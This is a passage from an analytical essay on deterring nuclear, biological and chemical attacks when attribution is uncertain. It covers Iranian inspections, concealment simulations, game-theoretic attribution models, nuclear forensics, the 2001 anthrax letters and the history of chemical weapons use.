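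In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged. A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. In June, Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the two sides had signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war and that inspections would resume. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that inspections had not resumed at the bombed sites by October, when the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran at a UN Security Council meeting to grant immediate access. Murphy reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the IAEA's November meeting were at the Bushehr power station.

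The IAEA therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material to other uses. It did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. The figure of 440 kilograms dates from before the attacks, so nobody outside Iran can say how much of the uranium is still usable.

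Iran now links the return of inspectors to a wider political agreement. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* reports that a deputy foreign minister has also suggested that requests to inspect the damaged sites are probably meant to show how well American weapons worked. Whether or not this is true, inspections can give an attacker useful information, so a country that expects more attacks has reason to refuse inspections, even though refusing makes others more suspicious.

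In late November 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that Iran had built underground sites because the United States and Israel threatened to attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). JNS's *Iran* reports that he denied intending to conceal nuclear work. He has an obvious interest in denying it, and Fordow was secret as well as underground. But his account of the threat is plausible, since Iran had seen Israel bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor.

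The strikes reduced the amount of uranium Iran could enrich at its known plants, but they also made outsiders less likely to notice if Iran built a weapon somewhere else. It is too early to say which effect will matter more.

### A simulated race between hiding and detection

Allison and Herzog ask how new technology might change the chance of detecting a secret nuclear programme. AI could replace some of the expertise that a programme needs, and 3D printing could make parts without drawing attention to foreign purchases. Better satellites, and AI that analyses their images, could help detectors. Their simulation gives each side a score and subtracts the detectors' score from the hiders' to produce a Relative Advantage Index (RAI). The hiders start at 20 and the detectors at 50, so the index starts at −30. The chance of detecting an attempt is

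0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(0.4·RAI))

Detection is almost certain while the detectors are well ahead. It falls quickly once the hiders overtake them, but never below 10%.

The hiders' score grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Allison and Herzog use three growth rates, which they call Limited, Disruptive and Transformative AI, with initial doubling times of about 36, 25 and 7 months. The detectors' score rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In an alternative "moonshot" programme, it rises by 12 points in year 1 and by 10 points in each of years 3 and 6, and the 0.4 in the formula becomes 0.6.

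The simulation assumes that countries make one secret attempt every twenty years on average, or 0.05 a year. Some runs add opportunism, which makes attempts up to four times as frequent once the hiders are far ahead. If N is the expected number of undetected attempts, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N). The table gives this chance over ten years.

| Scenario | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
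|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection helps a great deal if concealment improves slowly, but hardly at all if it improves very quickly and opportunism plays no part. Allison and Herzog conclude that when concealment improves fastest, governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce countries' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

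These results depend heavily on the assumed growth rates. Without opportunism, N is roughly 0.045 for every year the hiders are ahead, because about 90% of the 0.05 attempts a year then escape detection. The growth rate mostly determines when the hiders take the lead. By the paper's formulas, this happens after 6.3, 4.4 and 1.1 years with ordinary detection, and 10.3, 7.2 and 1.4 years with the moonshot.

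The moonshot's near-perfect result under Limited AI therefore depends heavily on the simulation ending after ten years. If it ran for twelve, the risk would be about 7%. The hiders always win eventually, because their ceiling of 120 is far above the detectors' highest score of 82.

The growth rates come from trends such as the spread of 3D printing, the doubling of transistor counts and recent progress in AI. Nobody has measured whether the ability to hide a nuclear programme grows at a similar rate. Better scores on engineering tests by language models, for example, do not proportionally reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs. Allison and Herzog allow for such physical limits through the ceiling, but they also assume its height.

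The paper supports its rate of 0.05 attempts a year partly by counting secret programmes discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody has found. It also says that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk when AI improves very fast. But its formula implies a fall of only about 6%, because 85% of attempts would still escape detection instead of 90%.

Allison and Herzog present their simulation as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast, and it leaves out preventive attack. If detection became as unreliable as in their fastest scenario, a country could no longer treat a lack of evidence as a sign that its rival had no programme. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, more countries might then build weapons in secret, and more might be attacked without having built any.

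## Hidden attackers and retaliation under uncertainty

An attacker that can hide its responsibility has little to fear from retaliation, however strong the victim's forces are. In the worked case from the first section, the expected loss from attacking was 68.4. If a, the chance of correct attribution, falls from 0.95 to 0.1, that loss falls to 7.2. This is less than the gain of 10, so attacking is worthwhile even for an attacker that doesn't fear being struck first.

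Doubt about who attacked also makes a victim less willing to retaliate, so a and r will often fall together. If both fell to 0.4, the expected cost would be 14.4, which is less than the 15 on the left side of the inequality, so deterrence would fail.

The inequality leaves out the chance that a victim blames an actor that did nothing. Suppose the victim is so suspicious of one country that the country has a 50% chance of being blamed if it attacks and a 35% chance if it doesn't. Only the difference of 15 percentage points deters it, so the deterrent effect is 0.9 × 0.15 × 0.8 × 100, or 10.8, rather than the 36 that a = 0.5 would give. Schelling's requirement of reassurance therefore applies to attribution too, because a country that expects to be punished for others' attacks loses less by launching its own.

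### Detection, identification, proof and timing

To attribute an attack, a victim has to notice it, work out who did it, and do both soon enough to act. The victim often has to convince other governments as well.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives three examples of mistakes in detecting or attributing cyberattacks. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or sabotage by their own people. European security researchers eventually found the worm. In 1998 the US Department of Defense noticed intruders in its networks, blamed Iraq, and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked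 like a Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the party's own Michigan branch had hired the hackers to run a test.

A government can retaliate without convincing anyone else who was responsible. If it wants other governments to impose sanctions or expel diplomats, as Britain did after the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, it needs them to believe its accusation. But the best evidence may come from an intercepted call or an informant, and publishing it could mean losing the source. *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*, published in The National Interest, argues that scientific evidence about a nuclear attack would need wide international acceptance to be credible.

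Delay can also protect an attacker from retaliation. If an investigation takes five years, the leaders who ordered the attack may have left office, and retaliation may look like starting a new war. But the public may demand a response within days, before investigators have much evidence.

If each of the four tasks had a two-thirds chance of success, given success in the others, the chance of completing all four would be about 20%, just low enough for deterrence to fail in the worked case.

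### Two suspects and a 75% threshold

How confident a victim can be about who attacked depends on the evidence and on how likely each suspect was to attack in the first place. Suppose a victim has two possible attackers, A and B, and retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure who did it. Investigators find evidence that points to A. Such evidence turns up after 80% of A's attacks, and it turns up after 20% of B's because B sometimes imitates A.

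If A and B attack equally often, out of 100 attacks by each, 80 of A's and 20 of B's leave this evidence. The victim can be 80% sure that A is guilty, so it retaliates. If B doubles its attacks, 80 of A's and 40 of B's leave the evidence. The victim is now only 67% sure that A is guilty, so it does not retaliate.

| How often B attacks, compared with A | Confidence that A is guilty | Retaliation against A? |
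|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 89% | Yes |
| Equally often | 80% | Yes |
| Twice as often | 67% | No |
| Four times as often | 50% | No |

A escapes punishment because B has become more aggressive, even though A's behaviour and the evidence have not changed. This gives A a reason to attack more often too.

### The model of Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky

Baliga and colleagues build this effect into a general model with several potential attackers and one defender. In each round, at most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to strike and decides whether to take it. The defender sees only a signal, not the decision itself. The signal represents all the defender's evidence, such as the location of the servers and the style of the malicious code, and one possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened. The defender then chooses whether to retaliate, and against whom.

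The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can see an attack where there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker.

Let y be the benefit to the defender of punishing a guilty attacker, measured against a cost of 1 for punishing an innocent one. The defender retaliates when its confidence is higher than 1 − y. With a y of 0.25, it needs to be more than 75% sure. The attacker's gain, x, is likewise measured against a cost of 1 for suffering retaliation. It attacks when

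x > (chance of retaliation if it attacks) − (chance of retaliation if it does not)

When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then face less retaliation after an attack, so they attack more often too. This feedback stops before everyone attacks all the time because the defender's suspicion of each attacker depends on how aggressive it is compared with the others. If every attacker doubled its rate of attack, each would look as suspicious as before, and false alarms would make up a smaller share of the apparent attacks. Each would therefore face at least as much retaliation as before, and the model has only one equilibrium.

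A country therefore can't deter its rivals one at a time. Baliga and colleagues criticise the 2018 American cyber strategy for focusing on China and Russia. Ignoring other attackers emboldens them, and their attacks then make China and Russia less likely suspects.

In the model, an attacker that wants to shift the blame does best to pose as a country that is already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and recognise. American officials say that Russian military intelligence disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. A bad reputation can also protect the country that has it. Chinese hackers can more easily deny their attacks once it is widely known that other hackers route theirs through China.

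### When better information backfires

Better detection does not always reduce the number of attacks a victim suffers. The paper shows this with an example that uses invented numbers, in which Iran is the victim and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. In each round, Israel, Saudi Arabia or nobody gets an opportunity to attack, with equal probability. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked.

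At first, Iran misses a third of all attacks. The other two-thirds of Israeli attacks produce signal 1. Saudi attacks produce signal 1 a third of the time and signal 2 a third of the time. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. After signal 1, the chance that Israel is guilty is

(0.8 × 2/3) / (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 16/21, or about 76%

Iran therefore retaliates against Israel after signal 1. It retaliates against Saudi Arabia after signal 2, which only a Saudi attack can produce. Neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia attacks when it has little to gain.

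Suppose that Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but that these produce signal 2. If nobody changed their behaviour, Iran would be only 38% sure after signal 2 that Saudi Arabia was the attacker, so it stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. This makes signal 1 less reliable too, because more of the attacks behind it are Saudi. Iran's confidence that signal 1 means an Israeli attack falls to 62%, so it also stops retaliating against Israel, and Israel starts attacking at every opportunity. Iran now detects more attacks but punishes none of them, and the chance of an attack in any round rises from 43% to 67%.

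Better identification can backfire even with a single suspect. Suppose suspicious traffic from North Korean servers appears after 75% of North Korean attacks and in 25% of rounds without an attack. The United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks in a quarter of rounds, which makes the United States exactly 50% sure when it sees the traffic.

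American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of its attacks. The code proves North Korea's guilt in those cases. But traffic without the code now follows only half of North Korean attacks, so it is weaker evidence than before. North Korea can attack in a third of the rounds before such traffic makes the United States 50% sure that North Korea is responsible. In this example, North Korea gains a third as much from attacking as it loses from retaliation, so a one-in-four chance of being punished is not enough to stop it.

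In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, as does detecting more attacks if the victim correctly identifies the attacker in all the new cases. A victim can even benefit from missing an attack if it would have been too unsure who was responsible to retaliate, because that attack no longer casts doubt on its other evidence.

A defender that can commit in advance should usually threaten more retaliation than it would choose after an attack, but sometimes it should threaten less when the evidence is ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, a defender that can't commit retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is clear or ambiguous, and the attacker strikes at every opportunity. A defender that can commit retaliates 75% of the time after clear evidence and never after ambiguous evidence, and the attacker strikes at only one opportunity in four. This result counts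 against proposals to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory. The paper also finds that a milder means of retaliation can weaken deterrence, because a defender unsure who attacked may use it instead of a harsher one.

These examples prove that better information can backfire, but they don't show how often it does. For it to backfire, attackers must know at least roughly what the victim can detect, since a secret improvement could only help the victim. The model also assumes that a victim certain of the attacker's identity would be willing to retaliate, but real victims may not be, especially if the attacker has nuclear weapons.

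### Whether mass killing is harder to hide

A deadlier attack may be easier to attribute. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, consider whether a government could give a terrorist group a nuclear weapon and escape retaliation by staying anonymous. No terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon, so they studied conventional attacks. Their dataset covered more than 18,000 attacks worldwide between 1998 and 2008, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013).

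Overall, researchers could name the attacker in only 40% to 45% of cases, according to Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*. But the rate rose with the number of people killed. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) gives the figures:

| Attacks | Share attributed |
|---|---|
| 0–4 deaths | 40% |
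| More than 100 deaths | 73% |
| At least 10 deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97% |

The 97% figure represents 36 of 37 attacks, as Lieber and Press report in *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a blog post about the article. They think the rate rises with the death toll because governments try harder to solve the worst attacks.

They think tracing the group to its sponsor should also be fairly easy. A government would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a competent group that it had worked with for years, and most such groups have one or two sponsors. Of the countries that sponsored terrorism at the time, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. At least one more country now fits that description, since the United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017.

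The inequality supports their conclusion, because a state has so much to lose from nuclear retaliation that even mediocre attribution may deter it. In the worked case, if the chance of identifying the group is 73%, deterrence holds as long as the chance of then tracing the group to its sponsor is above about 29%.

The figures are less convincing as a forecast of what would happen after a nuclear attack. Many terrorist groups want credit for their attacks, and one that wants to stay hidden may be harder to find than average. One reader of the blog post asked how many of the attributions depended on the group's own admission. Press had already pointed out that the United States firmly blamed al-Qaeda for the attacks of 11 September 2001 well before al-Qaeda claimed them. The link with the death toll may instead arise because large attacks usually need large organisations, which intelligence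 agencies are more likely to be watching already.

The rates count any attacker who was eventually named, however long that took, and 37 attacks is a small number. If we treat those attacks as a sample, the true rate could be as low as about 86%.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts the argument about sponsors but thinks theft is the more realistic danger. The world had about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a crude bomb needs a tiny fraction of that. Leah adds that the supplier might be an individual like A. Q. Khan. In either case, the government that made the material did not choose to attack. Threatening to hold it responsible might persuade it to guard its stocks better but could discourage it from reporting a theft.

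A sponsor might falsely claim that thieves had taken the weapon. Lieber and Press doubt that this would work. In The Wilson Quarterly's summary, they ask whether Israel would spare Iran after a nuclear attack by Hezbollah just because it was unsure who had supplied the bomb. It probably would not, and Iran's leaders presumably know that. But if everyone expects Iran to be blamed, another enemy of Israel could attack in the hope of escaping blame itself, as in the model of imperfect attribution.

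Firmly identifying the culprit does not guarantee punishment either. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, President George W. Bush warned that the United States would hold it "fully accountable" for passing on nuclear weapons or material. In April 2008 his government publicly accused North Korea of helping Syria build the reactor at al-Kibar, but six months later it took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism as part of a nuclear deal. Helping to build a reactor is far less serious than arming terrorists, so this case is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a nuclear attack.

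### What nuclear forensics can show

Nuclear forensics is the scientific analysis of nuclear material or of the debris from a nuclear explosion. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) describes the purpose of forensics as finding out the material's origin and history and, after an explosion, the device's design. It treats forensics as one part of the wider task of attribution.

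After an explosion, seismic and radiation measurements would quickly confirm that it was nuclear and give an estimate of its size. Teams would then have to collect debris from a radioactive city and send it to laboratories. The mix of isotopes could show whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium, and something about the plant or reactor that produced the material. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, so the proportions of the two suggest when someone last purified the plutonium.

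To name a country, analysts must compare these results with samples or records of known stockpiles. The comparison can fail if they have no sample or record of the right stockpile. Ruling out suspects is often easier than identifying the source. Even a perfect match shows only where the material came from, not whether a government gave it away, an employee sold it or a thief stole it.

Results would also arrive in stages. In American exercises, useful information began to arrive almost immediately, but the National Academies judged in a 2010 review that the full analysis took too long. The laboratories also had advance notice and fairly good data, which they would not have in a real attack. The National Academies concluded that the United States had substantial abilities in nuclear forensics, but not yet an operational programme.

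For this reason, *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) warned against relying heavily on forensics to deter states from supplying terrorists, though it called for the United States to develop the best methods it could. Lieber and Press reply that attribution has never depended mainly on forensics. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, credits phone intercepts, informants, ordinary police work and tips from allies. They add that officials who publicly complain about gaps in forensics may encourage enemies to think they could attack anonymously.

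### The 2001 anthrax letters

Biological attacks are harder to trace. The first sign may be a patient with an unexplained illness, days after the attacker has left, and doctors may mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one. *Deterrence without destruction* (Siegmann, 2024) concludes that deterrence by punishment does not work against biological weapons and recommends early detection and protective equipment instead. But in the worked case, a 21% chance of attribution was enough to deter a state, which suggests that punishment can sometimes work. Even so, finding the attacker can be difficult even with ample funding, as the American investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters showed.

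In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores from New Jersey. The first batch, postmarked a week after the 11 September attacks, went to news organisations. The second went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The letters praised Allah and called for death to America and Israel, and some officials and commentators suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq.

Doctors in Florida diagnosed the first case on 4 October, more than two weeks after the first postmark. The patient, a photo editor called Robert Stevens, died the next day. Officials initially suggested he might have caught the disease naturally. Spores leaked from the envelopes in sorting machines and killed two postal workers in Washington. A hospital worker in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut died later. In total, 22 people fell ill and five died.

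The FBI's investigation lasted more than eight years and involved over 10,000 interviews. In August 2002 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, publicly called Steven Hatfill a "person of interest". Hatfill was a scientist who had once worked at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Agents searched his home and followed him for months, but he was innocent. In 2008 the government agreed to pay him a settlement worth about $5.8 million, and it formally cleared him that August.

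By then investigators had come to suspect Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the same laboratory who had helped the FBI analyse the letters. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court ever tested the evidence. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in February 2010.

The scientific case relied on genetics. All the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which many laboratories used. When scientists grew the spores, a few colonies looked unusual because of mutations. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from laboratories and tested them for four of these mutations. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced them all to one flask in Ivins's care. But more than a hundred people may have had access to the flask or to material from it. If they were all equally suspect, the genetic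 match alone would leave each with at most a 1% chance of being guilty. The case against Ivins therefore depended on other evidence, such as his late nights in the laboratory before the mailings.

In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council reviewed the science at the FBI's request. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask as the source, but said the match was weaker than the Justice Department had suggested, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in other cultures. It concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, also criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests and the lack of a statistical measure of their uncertainty. The FBI maintained that it had never relied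 on the science alone.

The attack killed too few people to count towards Lieber and Press's 97%. But the FBI's investigation was one of the largest in its history, so a lack of effort can't explain why it took so long to reach an answer. If the same genetic evidence had pointed to a foreign government's laboratory, an American president would have had to decide, years after the attack, whether to retaliate based on a match that reviewers would later call inconclusive. If Ivins was the attacker, a threat to retaliate against other countries could not have deterred him.

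## The record of chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are much less lethal than nuclear weapons, but many more countries can make them, and governments have used them repeatedly. Researchers can therefore compare wartime leaders who used them with those who held back, a comparison that nuclear history since 1945 does not allow.

### The First World War

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the Allied trenches. A declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 had banned shells designed only to spread poisonous gas, but Germany argued that the ban did not cover cylinders. *The Future of Chemical Weapons*, published in The New Atlantis, traces the idea to the chemist Fritz Haber, who hoped gas would break the deadlock of trench warfare. The other major armies soon used gas too.

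According to *Trauma-toxicology*, armies in the First World War used about 125,000 tons of chemical agents, which killed about 90,000 people and injured 1.3 million. That is one death for every 1.4 tons. The war killed roughly nine million soldiers, so gas accounted for only about 1% of the deaths. By the usual estimates, more than half of those killed by gas were Russian troops, who had poor masks or none.

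Germany's enemies could and did retaliate, but Germany had by far the largest chemical industry in Europe, so it could expect a long head start. Britain first released chlorine five months after Ypres, at Loos, where some of it drifted back over British soldiers. By then neither side had reason to think that the other would stop using gas in response if it stopped first. Better masks also made retaliation less damaging, and armies already losing thousands of men a week to shells and bullets had little extra to fear from gas. In the inequality from the first section, attribution (a) and the willingness to retaliate (r) were close to certain, but the added damage from retaliation (R) was too small to deter.

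Gas did not decide the war. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* describes how armies used it in almost every large battle, in growing quantities, without achieving the breakthrough that commanders had hoped for.

### Why armies in Europe held back in the Second World War

The main powers in Europe had large stocks of gas in the Second World War, but none used it on a large scale in battle. Nazi Germany did use gas to murder millions of Jews and other prisoners, who could not retaliate. Moral objections to gas clearly did not stop Hitler from using it against them.

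Fear of retaliation is the most obvious explanation for restraint on the battlefield, and *Chemical weapons and deterrence* (Moon, 1984) treats the Second World War as a test case for it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons, but many countries reserved the right to respond in kind, so in practice it was a promise not to use them first. According to the New York Review of Books, the United States and Britain combined such a promise with a threat to retaliate. Bombers could by then carry gas to cities, so a government that started a gas war had far more to lose than in 1915. Hermann Ochsner, who had commanded Germany's chemical troops, later wrote that using gas against the Normandy landings could have had incalculable consequences for Germany because the Allies controlled the air.

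Germany also had tabun, the first nerve agent, which its chemists had discovered in the 1930s and which can kill within minutes. The Allies had no nerve agents. In May 1943 Hitler discussed gas with his armaments minister, Albert Speer, and Otto Ambros, a senior chemist at the company I.G. Farben. In trial testimony published by Mazal Library, Ambros recalled that Hitler thought Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros replied that he had good reason to believe other countries knew of it too, but he was wrong about the Allies.

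If Ambros's account is true, a weapon that did not exist helped to deter Germany, while Germany's real weapon deterred nobody because the Allies did not know about it. But Ambros gave this account while on trial for war crimes, and it made him look like a restraining influence. HistoryNet also questions how historians have usually interpreted the meeting. In testimony published by PHDN, Ambros described a further meeting with Speer in August 1944, at which supporters of using gas raised the subject again.

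A different explanation is that armies were not ready for gas and did not want it. Many officers disliked a weapon that drifted with the wind and that masks could defeat. Contaminated ground would also have slowed the fast armoured advances on which Germany relied, and its army still used large numbers of horses, which are hard to protect. *Which norms matter?* (Legro, 1997) compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Governments had tried to restrict all three but kept to the restrictions only for gas. Legro argues that each military's culture, meaning the kind of fighting it preferred, explains this better than the strength of the rules.

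However, the rules may have helped to shape those preferences. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, cites evidence that Germany gave chemical weapons low priority partly because of the legal ban. If so, the norm partly caused the unpreparedness. Price and Tannenwald, in *The Culture of National Security*, add that the United States did not use gas against Japan even though Japan could not have retaliated effectively. Gas might have saved American lives in the assaults on fortified islands, but President Roosevelt strongly opposed using it.

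The taboo against gas was weakest when leaders thought they might lose. In 1940 the British government prepared to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed in Britain, though it had promised not to use gas first. In July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on German cities, and they advised against it. Price concludes that the taboo survived partly through luck, because the circumstances most likely to break it never arose. The restraint then strengthened the taboo. At an American Senate hearing about Iraq, one argument for condemning gas was that even Hitler had not used it in the Second World War.

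Fear of retaliation, armies' reluctance to use chemical weapons and the norm against them all discouraged their use in Europe during the Second World War, so it is impossible to tell from the war which mattered most. Fear of retaliation probably mattered more to Hitler than the norm did, since his regime used gas to murder people who could not fight back.

### Victims who could not retaliate

Between the world wars and afterwards, governments mostly used gas against opponents who had none. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol, but it dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935–36. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion but left out oil, which the Italian army needed most. According to an article in War on the Rocks, leading members of the League made no effort to punish the gas attacks, and European governments had also stayed silent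 about Spain's use of mustard gas in Morocco in the 1920s. The article attributes this largely to contempt for the victims.

Japan used gas many hundreds of times in China between 1937 and 1945. In June 1942 Roosevelt warned that the United States would retaliate in kind if the attacks continued, but Japan kept using gas in China. It never used gas on a large scale against American forces, who could have retaliated directly. Egypt used gas in Yemen between 1963 and 1967 against royalist fighters and the villages that supported them. The Red Cross reported evidence of the attacks, but the United Nations imposed no penalty.

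Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983, including the first known battlefield use of tabun. In March 1988 it also gassed the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja. Government Executive's *Why America Cares About Chemical Weapons* (2017) puts the death toll at 6,800, though other estimates are closer to 5,000. The United States saw Iraq as a barrier against Iran and told its diplomats to say that Iran was partly responsible. It also backed a UN Security Council resolution that called on both countries to refrain from using chemical weapons.

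| Victim | Could it retaliate with gas? | Outside response |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Sanctions for the invasion, but not on oil |
| China, 1937–45 | Hardly at all | An American threat to retaliate, never carried out |
| Yemeni royalists, 1963–67 | No | No penalty |
| Iran, 1983–88 | Not at first, and little later | Resolutions, but continued support for Iraq |

These victims were weak in other ways too, and their troops had little protection. Gas works best against people who have no masks and cannot move away, so a larger gain (G), rather than a low chance of retaliation, may explain part of its use in these wars. The Iran-Iraq War had also settled into trenches and mass infantry attacks, much like the First World War.

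### Who used gas first

Koblentz observes that whenever lethal chemical weapons were used in a twentieth-century war, the state that started the war used them first. His confirmed cases are Germany in the First World War, the Allies who intervened in the Russian civil war, Italy in Ethiopia, Japan in China, Egypt in Yemen and Iraq against Iran. He uses the pattern to argue that chemical and biological weapons appeal mainly to states that want to overturn the existing order. If attackers and defenders were equally likely to use gas first, the chance that attackers would do so in all six cases would be about 1.6%.

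This figure makes the pattern look easier to interpret than it is. States usually attack opponents they think are weaker, and weaker opponents are less likely to have gas. Iraq started its war with Iran in 1980 but began using lethal gas only after Iran had driven it back and was attacking Iraqi territory. It is debatable whether Egypt started the war in Yemen, because it entered a civil war at one side's invitation. Spain, which is not on Koblentz's list, began using gas after Moroccan rebels had disastrously defeated its army.

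Chris Quillen, cited in War on the Rocks, argues that Arab governments used gas as a last resort, after long wars in which conventional forces had failed. This pattern is closer to the British plans of 1940 than to the idea of gas as a weapon for surprise attacks. It also suggests that a state may be harder to deter when it is losing a war than when it is planning one.

### Iraq's restraint in 1991

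In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and in January 1991 an American-led coalition attacked to drive it out. Price quotes an American intelligence officer who expected the war to be "chemical probably from the very first hour". Iraq had thousands of chemical munitions and recent experience of using them. It fired conventional missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, but there is no good evidence that it used chemical weapons against the coalition.

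A week before the Gulf War, the American secretary of state, James Baker, gave Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, a letter from President George H. W. Bush. In it, Bush threatened "the strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oilfields. He did not mention nuclear weapons, but Aziz later told UN inspectors that Iraq had understood the letter as a nuclear threat. Baker wrote in his memoirs that Bush had already decided not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons. If Aziz was telling the truth, a threat that Bush did not intend to carry out was credible enough to deter Iraq from using chemical weapons.

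Aziz had reasons to say this whether or not it was true. It made Iraq's restraint look sensible instead of weak, and it supported Iraq's claim that its weapons were only a deterrent. Koblentz reports that UN inspectors found evidence that Iraq had also planned to use them in surprise attacks.

Iraqi recordings captured after the 2003 invasion provide better evidence, because Saddam Hussein did not expect outsiders to hear them. In a recording from January 1991, he asked his officials whether the chemical and germ warheads were ready and named Saudi and Israeli cities as targets. He said Iraq would use the weapons only if forced to. This supports the view that he was keeping them in reserve in case his government faced destruction, but it does not show that he feared nuclear retaliation in particular, since a march on Baghdad could also have ended his rule.

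Bush's letter gives another reason for doubt, because it made the same threat about Kuwait's oil wells and Iraq set fire to hundreds of them anyway. So Saddam either didn't believe all of the threat or didn't think the wells were worth a nuclear attack. Iraq also had little chance to gain anything from gas, because coalition troops had protective suits, controlled the air and won the ground war in about 100 hours. Scott Sagan warned in 2000 that if American leaders credit vague nuclear threats with success and repeat them, they may one day feel obliged to carry one out.

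Saddam did not use chemical weapons against the coalition, but *The Future of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Caves and Carus, 2021) notes that he used them against Shia Iraqis who rebelled in March 1991, days after the ceasefire. He had the same weapons in both cases, so the comparison is strong evidence that he considered what an opponent could do to him in return. But it doesn't show whether he feared the coalition's nuclear weapons, its powerful conventional army, or both.

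### Syria and the red line

Syria began making chemical weapons in the late 1970s, mainly to deter Israel. The weapons did not prevent Israel from bombing the reactor at al-Kibar in 2007. When civil war broke out in 2011, Bashar al-Assad's government already had chemical weapons, and the rebels could not retaliate in kind.

In August 2012 President Obama said that moving or using "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" would cross a red line. A year later an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Eastern Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus. Obama threatened air strikes but first asked for approval from Congress, which seemed likely to refuse. Russia then helped arrange a deal. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supervised the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile,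 which was complete by January 2016.

The threat had failed as deterrence but worked quite well as compellence, since Syria gave up most of its sarin without a strike. However, Syria had not declared everything, and chlorine attacks began again in early 2014. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so nobody could remove it from the country.

Caves and Carus cite a Global Public Policy Institute count of at least 349 chemical attacks in Syria by May 2020, almost all by the government. More than 300 chlorine attacks killed about 200 people but injured more than 5,000. Gas sank into the tunnels and cellars where people sheltered from ordinary bombs, and it frightened them into leaving rebel areas. One veteran rebel thought chemical weapons had won the war for the government.

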